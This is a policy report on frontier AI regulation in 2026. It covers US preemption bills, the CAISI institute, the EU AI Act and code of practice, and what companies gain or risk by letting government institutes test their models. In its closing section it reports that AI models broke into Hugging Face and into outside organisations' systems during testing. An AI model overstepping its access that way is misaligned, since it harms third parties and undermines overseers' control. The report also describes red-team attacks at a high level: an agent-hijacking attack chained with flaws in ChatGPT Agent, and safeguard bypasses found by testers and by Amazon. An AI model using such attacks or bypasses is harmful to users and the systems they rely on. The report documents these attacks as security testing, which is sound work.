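The White House had published its own framework in March 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from the White House’s Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, it recommended that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" but would let them keep enforcing general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety. It also opposed creating any new federal body to make AI rules, as Baker Donelson's *Emerging Federal AI Policy* explains. Companies would therefore have faced neither state rules on AI development nor a new federal regulator.

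On 4 June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed more of an exchange in a discussion draft. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would put CAISI into law and, for three years, override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI.

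In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The plan would also cover models that evade oversight inside the company and the theft of model weights. Breaking the safety rules could cost a developer up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the largest developers would face audits twice a year.

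According to Trahan's office, the draft would override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. It would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and overriding it.

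Supporters of a single national rule argue that a model released in one state is released in all of them, so the strictest or oddest state law can end up governing the whole country. In its 2025 submission, OpenAI counted 781 AI bills introduced in the states that year. In January 2026, a coalition wrote to Congress that temporary preemption would give companies a "single, predictable standard" while lawmakers worked on a lasting one, and noted that Congress has done this in other sectors (*Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, 2026, on the R Street Institute's website). The federal government also has the classified knowledge needed to judge some weapons risks, which a state regulator would struggle to get.

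The number of state bills is weaker evidence for a national rule than it looks, because most never become law and OpenAI's count covers all AI bills, not only those on the safety of frontier models. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois "share common requirements". If so, complying with all three shouldn't be very hard. The better argument for a national rule is that the next state to pass a law might set different requirements.

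Critics of the Obernolte–Trahan draft objected mainly to its preemption of state laws. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn today's minimum rules into a maximum. He argued that states had protected the public for two decades while Congress stalled. ARI had campaigned alongside the technology companies two years earlier to put the institute into law, but was now running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but thought it too weak to justify overriding the states.

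In 2025, OpenAI in effect proposed exchanging binding duties for voluntary ones. Its proposal would have overridden state laws, and companies would have promised only to cooperate with an institute that could not compel them. The 2026 proposals fit that description less well because they include federal duties with penalties. Their danger is a period in which neither the state nor the federal rules would work. In a markup of OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that Congress can override state laws on the day it passes a bill, but the methods, definitions and assessors that the federal system needs would take years to develop.

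CAISSI's budget matters because OpenAI's plan, in the same markup, would let a developer release its model if the centre doesn't finish evaluating it in time. A small, slow CAISSI would therefore weaken the requirement, which would benefit a developer that had already been freed from state law. OpenAI's request for more money and staff for the centre counts in its favour, since it would make the test harder to avoid. Congress could also guard against the problem by delaying preemption until the centre had completed its first evaluations on time.

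Some people who worry about AI risk are open to the exchange. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi thought OpenAI's version could be the "Minimum Viable Deal" if the details were good. Most of the disputed details, including what counts as a "severe risk", are still undefined.

### Where the bills stand after the elections

Putting the centre into law is much less controversial than preemption. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a separate bill by Obernolte that would put the centre into law without preemption. Babin calls it the AI Security and Innovation Act in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. The bill would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name.

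The main open question was funding. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice the present budget, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it because, he said, nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on the number of technical experts it could hire. Babin, a Texas Republican, supported a higher figure but did not want it to endanger the bill. Even the $100 million amendment would only have authorised spending, because Congress provides the money in separate annual bills.

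Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, reintroduced their Future of AI Innovation Act on 26 February 2026. The bill would authorise CAISI to develop voluntary standards and benchmarks, and would set up sites for testing AI at national laboratories, according to an *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Young's office, lists endorsements of the bill, including one from the software trade association SIIA, which argued that NIST was short of resources.

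Legislators have pursued the binding duties separately. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The stand-alone bill, drawn from the Obernolte–Trahan draft, would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers.

None of these bills appears to have become law by the November elections. Any still pending when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight, but won't end the patchwork of state laws.

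A bill that only establishes the centre has a good chance of being reintroduced, since both parties have sponsored one in each chamber. Preemption of state laws looks harder to pass. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected the Obernolte–Trahan draft within hours, although several of their colleagues had helped release it. President Trump wants preemption and would have to sign any law. Companies that want it therefore have a reason to keep it attached to the popular parts of the package, including CAISSI, which could delay the money they say the centre needs.

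### What companies have to disclose about lobbying

American law requires more disclosure of lobbying than British law, but it leaves out much of the contact between companies and institutes. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies that employ lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress listing their total lobbying spending, the bills and subjects they lobbied on, and the chambers and agencies they contacted.

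The Act covers contact with members of Congress and their staff, White House staff and the most senior officials elsewhere. It doesn't cover contact with most career staff at an agency such as NIST, or written responses to a published request for comments. A company's engineers can therefore discuss a draft standard with CAISI's engineers for months without anyone reporting it as lobbying. The Act would cover contact with three of the centre's officials if the White House carries out its plan to bring them onto its own staff.

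Organisations on the EU's Transparency Register estimate, within broad bands, what they spend each year on influencing EU institutions. They must be registered to get many meetings with senior officials, who publish lists of whom they met. The British register covers only consultants who lobby ministers or the most senior civil servants for paying clients. A company's own lobbyists don't have to register, and nobody has to publish what they spent. British departments list ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject.

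OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in the United States in 2025. The year before, OpenAI had reported about $1.8 million and Anthropic $720,000. Meta reported about $26 million for 2025, but it lobbies on many things besides AI. In Europe, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the register's entries in 2025 and calculated that the whole digital industry spent €151 million a year on lobbying.

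Campaign groups have much more money. Leading the Future, a political action committee that can accept unlimited donations, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Its backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The Next Web reports that the group campaigns against state AI rules and pledged $5 million to the race for governor of Florida. Brockman gave his own money, so OpenAI could support state bills in California while its president helped fund a campaign against state rules elsewhere. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

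These figures can't show how much anyone spent on the institutes. A company reports one total for all its lobbying in a quarter, which may cover chip exports, copyright, data centres and tax as well as CAISSI. Campaign groups spend their money on candidates, and their advertisements may not mention AI. Some of the most visible advocacy for the institute, such as the letters of 2024, cost almost nothing. American reports also don't show which side a company took, so a company that wanted to double CAISSI's budget and one that wanted to close the centre could list the same bill in the same words.

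## How do voluntary standards become binding on the companies that helped write them?

A voluntary standard becomes binding when someone attaches a consequence to ignoring it. Legislatures, regulators, government buyers, courts, insurers and customers can all do this, often without changing the text. A company that argued over "should" and "could" in a NIST consultation may therefore later have the same sentence applied to it through a statute or a lawsuit.

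### Laws that point to a standard

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits a few uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1) or another recognised risk framework. Companies don't have to follow the NIST guide, but one that ignores it may lose this defence against penalties of up to $200,000 per violation.

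The Act refers to the "most recent version" of the guide, so if NIST revises the guide, the conditions of the Texas defence change too, without a vote in the state legislature. Companies that comment on the next version will in effect also be commenting on those conditions.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered broader protection. Companies accused of letting an AI system discriminate could cite compliance with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, or with the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, in their defence. But in 2025 the legislature postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026, and lawmakers went on debating a replacement, so the 2024 text isn't a reliable basis for planning. Montana requires less. Operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI need a risk policy that "considers" NIST's framework or a similar one, so they can consider a practice and reject it.

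California's SB 53 makes a developer's own promises enforceable. Since 1 January 2026, it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The requirement covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", but the developer chooses which ones. If the developer breaks its framework, the state attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

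This gives a cautious lawyer a reason to keep the framework vague, because a developer is less likely to break vague commitments. The developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

SB 53 also links to federal guidance through its rules on incident reporting. Developers must report serious safety incidents to California's emergency services office, which may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. A developer that chooses the alternative breaks California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. NIST now lists a CAISSI document on key practices for incident readiness and response during training and evaluation. California could designate a document like that only if its reporting standards were at least roughly as strict as the state's. If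 California did so, advice from an institute with no powers would become enforceable in the state where most of the leading developers have their headquarters. Congress could undo much of this by overriding state law.

### What signing the EU code changes

The EU's code of practice gives developers of general-purpose AI models one voluntary way to meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. The Act requires these developers to document their models and have a policy on copyright. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission confirmed the code as an official compliance tool in August 2025.

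A signatory can rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same duties, but must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) describes this difference as legal certainty. Bertuzzi also expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The Act supports the expectation of smaller fines, since the Commission must take commitments under a code into account when it sets them. Signing doesn't give immunity, though, and a signatory that ignores the code can no longer use it to show compliance.

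The European Commission lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the best-known Chinese developers, are not among them.

Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice. Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, who said that the code created legal uncertainties and included measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". If Kaplan is right about the scope, companies that signed have accepted duties that EU legislators never passed. But by refusing, Meta gave up the easier way of proving that it complies with the Act.

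xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It considered the other two, on transparency and copyright, harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025). It therefore has to show by other means that it meets those duties. The American government also objected, and accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, Bertuzzi reported. "Forcing" is too strong, as Meta's refusal shows, but a company choosing between a ready-made proof and an argument with its regulator is not under the same conditions as one deciding whether to answer a NIST consultation.

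### Harmonised standards

Developers can rely on the code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties, and a harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect.

The Commission first asks the European standards bodies to write a standard that supports a particular law. Once their committees have agreed on a text and the Commission is satisfied with it, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. From then on, authorities must presume that a company following the standard complies with the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still challenge the company, but they have to show what is wrong. A company that uses another method must itself show that it complies.

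In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* that a harmonised standard is part of EU law, even though a private body writes it and its use is voluntary. The case was about crushed stone used under buildings in Dublin, but the same principle applies to AI, so an engineer on a standards committee may be helping to write text that judges will later interpret.

The AI standards took longer than the Commission had planned, which delayed the rules that relied on them. The standards first requested concern high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules for these systems, with the timing tied to whether the standards were ready. The final amendments instead set fixed dates of 2 December 2027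 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Companies that help write standards can therefore gain time when the committee is slow, even if nobody intends to stall.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The delay didn't affect general-purpose models. Their developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) explains that the European Commission could not investigate or fine them for another year. In the meantime, it collected information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them. These exchanges resembled an institute's ordinary work with companies, except that both sides knew when the Commission would gain the power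 to penalise the developers.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to:

- demand information and documents;
- get access to a model and evaluate it;
- order a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk;
- restrict a model's availability in the EU, or have it withdrawn;
- impose fines.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with €50 billion in turnover could owe up to €1.5 billion. For a start-up, €15 million could be more than it earns in a year, although fines must be proportionate.

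The EU's AI Office can demand access for evaluations, while CAISI has to negotiate for it. The European Commission can fine developers just for refusing a request for information, so they can't avoid an evaluation by staying silent, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The Commission has also adopted detailed rules on how it selects independent experts to help with evaluations.

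The AI Office still needs people who can use these powers. Lawfare cites a report by the Swiss think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An office short of specialists will probably rely heavily on the code, because checking a developer against a written list is easier than assessing an unfamiliar method. The Commission is reportedly planning its first formal investigations of frontier developers.

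### Government purchasing

A government can impose a standard on its suppliers by writing it into contracts, without passing a law. The Pentagon has done this with NIST's SP 800-171, a set of practices for protecting sensitive government information on contractors' computers. NIST cannot make anyone follow it, but a supplier that falsely reports compliance to the Pentagon can face a claim for defrauding the government. MorseCorp, a defence contractor, gave itself a score of 104 out of a possible 110, which a consultant later put at −142. In 2025 the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle such a claim.

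CAISI's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), a federal purchasing agency, could also lead to binding requirements. It supports evaluating models at the point of purchase for USAi, a platform where federal agencies can try and use commercial AI. The agreement is between two government bodies and places no duties on companies. It would begin to bind vendors if GSA set a minimum test result or wrote CAISI's test methods into its contracts. NIST's summary of the agreement mentions neither step.

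Such a condition would cover only companies that want to sell to the government, and the government could change it through a new contract, without a new law. The way CAISI runs a benchmark could then affect a developer's federal sales. For example, a test that counts a cautious refusal as a wrong answer would favour vendors whose models refuse less.

### Courts

Courts can give a voluntary standard legal weight even if no legislator or buyer has adopted it. In a negligence case, the jury usually has to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a published standard is evidence of what careful people in the field do.

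The Illinois Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965). A college football player had lost his leg after a hospital treated a fracture badly. The court allowed the jury to consider the standards of a private accreditation body, along with state regulations and the hospital's own bylaws. The standards helped the jury judge what the hospital should have known and done, but they weren't conclusive.

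Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Though few tug owners supplied radios at the time, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution, and that courts must ultimately decide what is required.

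A plaintiff could use NIST's guidance on model misuse (AI 800-1) in the same way. A developer that had commented on the draft would struggle to argue that it had never heard of the recommended practice. The 2024 draft advised developers to write down an unacceptable level of risk, and a developer that did so and then exceeded it would have given the plaintiff excellent evidence. It is much harder to prove that a developer exceeded the looser "risk tolerances" of the 2025 draft.

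### Insurers and customers

Private companies can also require a standard as a condition of doing business. Card networks did this with PCI DSS, a set of security rules for handling payment cards, and most shops follow it so they can accept cards.

Something similar has begun in AI. *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) mentions AIUC-1, a standard for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025. AIUC developed it with several prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives from large businesses, and also arranges insurance for AI agents. A vendor that passes the audit can show the result to customers and insurers. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurance policies, has offered insurers clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A vendor whose ordinary policy has such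 a clause will need separate cover, and the insurer that provides it can decide which practices to require.

Insurers have a good reason to choose practices that work, because they pay when the practices fail. But they can only cover losses they can estimate and afford. An insurer may care a great deal about a customer service agent that promises refunds it shouldn't, but have little to offer against a catastrophe that would bankrupt the insurer too.

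### Pledges without penalties

Companies have also signed promises that nobody can enforce directly. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman) announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The one-page accord has four layers of controls and audits. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment in areas such as hacking and biology. An internal team makes sure these controls work, an external auditor or evaluator checks them, and an independent board committee oversees the results. Deutscher notes that several signatories already did some of this.

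The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed with the administration's AI task force to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that they committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out, so a company could meet every deadline without completing an audit.

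The accord has no penalties and doesn't require anyone to publish audit results, but its text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

Even a law with the same content would leave each company free to develop as fast as it liked. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled this for three competing developers, assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe if they race. Raising the share of computing power that each developer uses for safety from 5% to 25% cuts the risk only to about 54%, partly because they also race faster. Adding a common limit on research cuts it to about 4%. If just one developer slows down to the level of the common limit, the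 industry gets about 27% of the benefit of binding all three. The percentages depend on the assumptions, which Gan presents as a scenario and not an estimate. The model doesn't measure how well audits work, but it shows why a developer might keep a promise to hire an auditor and break a promise to slow down, since only slowing down helps its competitors.

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026 covers more but commits companies less firmly. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down models they control. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies also agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and build early-warning systems for serious incidents.

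The Dutch government lists nine countries and nine companies as signatories. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies, the tenth being Sakana AI. The United States took part in the talks but didn't sign. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it is too weak to be effective.

The table shows which large developers and suppliers signed each text, using the Dutch list for Paris.

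| Company | EU code | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| Meta | No | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | No | Yes | No |

Meta signed the text that carried no penalties and refused the one with legal consequences. That fits Kaplan's complaint about legal uncertainty, but it also suggests that signing an unenforceable pledge is weak evidence of what a company would accept as law.

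A pledge can still gain some legal force by accident. American consumer law prohibits deceptive statements, and the Federal Trade Commission has used it since the late 1990s against companies that broke their own privacy policies, even though no general federal law required them to have one. A company that falsely told customers an independent auditor had checked its models would run a similar risk. The risk would be much lower if the company had said only that it "will aim" to have them checked.

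### How one technical choice moves the costs

Once a standard becomes binding, technical details such as compute thresholds determine which companies must comply. The EU AI Act presumes that a model is in its strictest category if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would normally have to manage systemic risks in Europe, but would not be a frontier developer in California.

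A company can easily calculate how many operations a training run will use before it starts. But a threshold based on that number can miss a model that is dangerous because of better methods rather than more computing. A capability threshold, such as "can help a novice make a biological weapon", is closer to the real concern, but it requires every developer near the line to run expensive tests to find out whether the rule applies. The expense is small for a company that already employs biosecurity specialists but serious for one that would have to hire them.

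The choice of test has a similar effect. Rerunning an automated benchmark like DualChem costs only the price of the computing, while an uplift study needs human participants, a comparison group and people qualified to mark the results. If a full set of uplift studies cost $5 million for each new model, that would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a developer earning $50 billion and 10% for one earning $50 million. Large developers release more models, but not a thousand times more, so the studies would still take a larger share of the small developer's revenue.

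The EU code requires less testing for a model that is at least as safe as a reference model that has already been fully assessed. This avoids needless repetition, but the developer has to know the reference model in detail, and the code assumes that developers have this knowledge of their own models. An established company can compare a new model with its previous one, while a newcomer has no previous model and is unlikely to get detailed access to a competitor's.

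Drafters can soften these effects with revenue thresholds, shared public tests or free help from an institute. Each remedy has drawbacks. A revenue threshold, for instance, would exempt a small company even if its model were very dangerous.

### Workable rules or protected incumbents?

The case for letting companies help draft standards is that they know what is feasible. An official who has never trained a model may demand a test that nobody can run, or one that developers can pass without making their models safer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, used this argument for the EU code, calling it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. Most of the leading Western developers then signed the code, which they might not have done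 if officials had written it alone.

Small companies can benefit too. Lane (2026) notes in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, that shared norms are meant to help developers with fewer resources "innovate with confidence". A start-up that can follow a published method doesn't have to invent one or pay lawyers to defend it.

Critics would read Virkkunen's sentence as an admission. Large companies have the most staff to send, and they will naturally describe their existing practice as best practice. When that practice becomes law, they already comply and their competitors have to catch up. The White House accord could have this result even if nobody intends it. Its six signatories, none of them a small developer, are to meet regularly to set safety standards, and the text anticipates a law. Gan says these meetings may also raise antitrust concerns.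 Lane accepts that standards can exclude competitors and gives the example of governments using them as barriers to trade.

However, the large companies' behaviour doesn't fit a simple story of capture. Meta did not sign the EU code and small firms such as Pleias and Dweve did, which would be surprising if the code mainly protected incumbents. Large developers also disagree about open models, copyright and how much to publish, so a rule that suits one may hurt another. The risk of capture seems greatest in details where they share an interest and which outsiders rarely notice, such as the rule on reference models.

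Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring how AI standards affect innovation and trust. Lane's report proposes collecting data before and after a standard takes effect and comparing the companies it affects with a similar group. Measuring costs this way would mean asking small developers, before a standard binds them, what they spend on testing and documentation. NIST could still do this for its zero drafts. In Europe, it is too late to collect such data from most of the companies that signed the code, because they have been working under it since 2025.

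## What does a company gain and risk by taking part?

A company that lets an institute test its models may learn of faults its own staff missed, and it gets to talk to officials while rules are still in draft. It also has to commit staff time, share some confidential information and sometimes delay a launch. The public may also want a test that the company has good commercial reasons to refuse.

### What companies get out of it

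The best-documented gain is in security. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's team first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The team then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following an attacker's instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

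CAISI had early access to the product but seems to have found both flaws after release. UK AISI started earlier, attacking prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025, two months before ChatGPT Agent came out and three months before GPT-5. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, some on ways to get harmful material past the moderation system. OpenAI changed its product settings, its enforcement and the training of the smaller models (classifiers) that screen requests.

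OpenAI gave the testers help that no criminal would get, letting them read the reasoning of its internal monitoring models and turning off the system that bans suspicious accounts. Some of the weaknesses would have been very hard to find from outside, so the number of reports probably overstates the danger removed. OpenAI says that by the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. NIST also credits this work with concrete improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic, though both sides of a partnership have a reason to call it a success.

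The benefit of access to classified knowledge is harder to assess. CAISI can bring in evaluators from other agencies, but a company may learn only that its model gave a dangerous answer, not which secret made it dangerous. Its engineers then know where to strengthen a safeguard, but have a harder time checking that the fix works. Companies can hardly publish examples, so outsiders largely have to trust that the benefit is real.

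It is easier to show that participating companies learn about policy early. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes ten weeks of work with the White House, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and security agencies on the approach behind the June 2026 order on early access. A company in that position can object to an unworkable rule, or at least prepare for it, before most of its competitors have read it.

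Testing can also make a company's claims more credible. Anthropic reported that CAISI researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A government's own report, such as NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, should be more convincing because customers don't have to rely on the company's summary. It is unclear whether this increases sales. OpenAI lists greater adoption of AI among the results of its collaborations but gives no figures.

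### Staff time and delay

UK AISI and OpenAI met about once a week from May to August 2025, and OpenAI built special configurations for the testers. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, set up dedicated teams for joint research and provide a "significant compute allocation". Anthropic didn't publish the cost. The engineers who can answer a tester's questions would often otherwise be fixing faults or preparing the launch.

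A serious finding or a government that wants more time can delay a release. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent 12 days in a limited preview at the government's request. Some of the loss from a delay isn't due to testing, though, because a company that launches a product with a serious fault may have to withdraw it later.

Fixing a fault can also make the product worse. After Amazon's researchers got around the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

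Testing can also damage a company's reputation. When agents attacked real targets during UK AISI's hacking exercise in July 2026, news reports named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, although customers could not buy the configurations involved.

### Where legal protection for secrets ends

A thief who copied a model's weights could do far more damage than one who learned a test result. A company can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on its own computers and letting testers use the model remotely. Classified testing may require a copy on government machines, in which case the company depends on the government's security.

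Under the federal Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's secrets without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. The company can't sue under the Act. It can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing the material, but neither a court order nor punishing the official restores the value of a secret that has already leaked.

The Freedom of Information Act exempts a company's trade secrets and confidential commercial information from public requests for records. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information qualifies as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. A company therefore has good reason to get that promise in writing and mark its documents. Agencies must generally warn a company before releasing material it has marked,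 which gives the company time to object.

The exemption is weaker for the institute's own findings. Courts have generally held that it doesn't cover information an agency produces itself, unless releasing it would reveal what the company supplied. A report that a model failed 40 of 100 tests might be harder to withhold than the company's own documents, unless the report is classified or protected by a CRADA. British law also exempts confidential and commercially sensitive information, but officials who withhold information on the grounds of commercial harm must weigh that harm against the public interest in disclosure.

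These laws mainly keep a company's material from the public and its competitors. They do much less to stop officials from sharing it with colleagues elsewhere in government for official purposes. CAISI's agreements are partly designed for such sharing, and NIST describes them as a way to ensure "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities".

An institute may also share its findings with institutes in other countries. When the American institute signed its first agreements in 2024, NIST announced that it would prepare its feedback to OpenAI and Anthropic in close collaboration with the British institute. A company that objects to such sharing needs a clause that names the agencies and governments allowed to see its material, what they may use it for, and when they must delete it.

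### Cooperation with one agency gives no shelter from another

Anthropic had been working with the American institute for about a year and a half when the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The designation followed a dispute over how the military could use Claude, in which Anthropic refused to authorise mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare in its contract.

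According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon ended its contracts with Anthropic, started removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from giving Anthropic subcontracts. Anthropic gave the court evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

A federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A judge in California had ruled that summer that the Pentagon acted illegally when it used a different rule to punish the company for its criticism. Anthropic asked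 the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case on 13 October, and the case was still open in November.

Passing CAISI's tests could not have settled this dispute, because CAISI measures a model's capabilities and the Pentagon was worried about what the company might do to the model later. The government still wanted the technology. MeriTalk reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said Anthropic was "not going to be a vendor" but that agencies were using its Mythos model to find and patch their own vulnerabilities.

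The export controls of June 2026 came from an agency even closer to CAISI, its parent, the Commerce Department. The department acted three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreigners, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable was available again on 1 July, 19 days later.

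The government and Anthropic disagree about who was at fault. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the government's concerns. Anthropic found that less capable models, including a competitor's, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. That is a good argument that the bypass added little danger, but Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a commercial interest in the result because its product was off the market.

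Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, thought the order looked like "an ongoing vendetta" even if the security concern was real. He told Breaking Defense, in *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (2026), that companies on good terms with the administration would also notice how suddenly the government could damage their business.

Still, staying away from CAISI would not have protected Anthropic, because the government learned of the bypass from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. CAISI's researchers later tested the repaired safeguards, and their support may have helped get the controls lifted, though no one outside the negotiations can tell how much.

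### Is candour punished?

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The European Commission is now preparing formal investigations of both companies, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission has confirmed only that it asked both companies for information and is assessing their replies.

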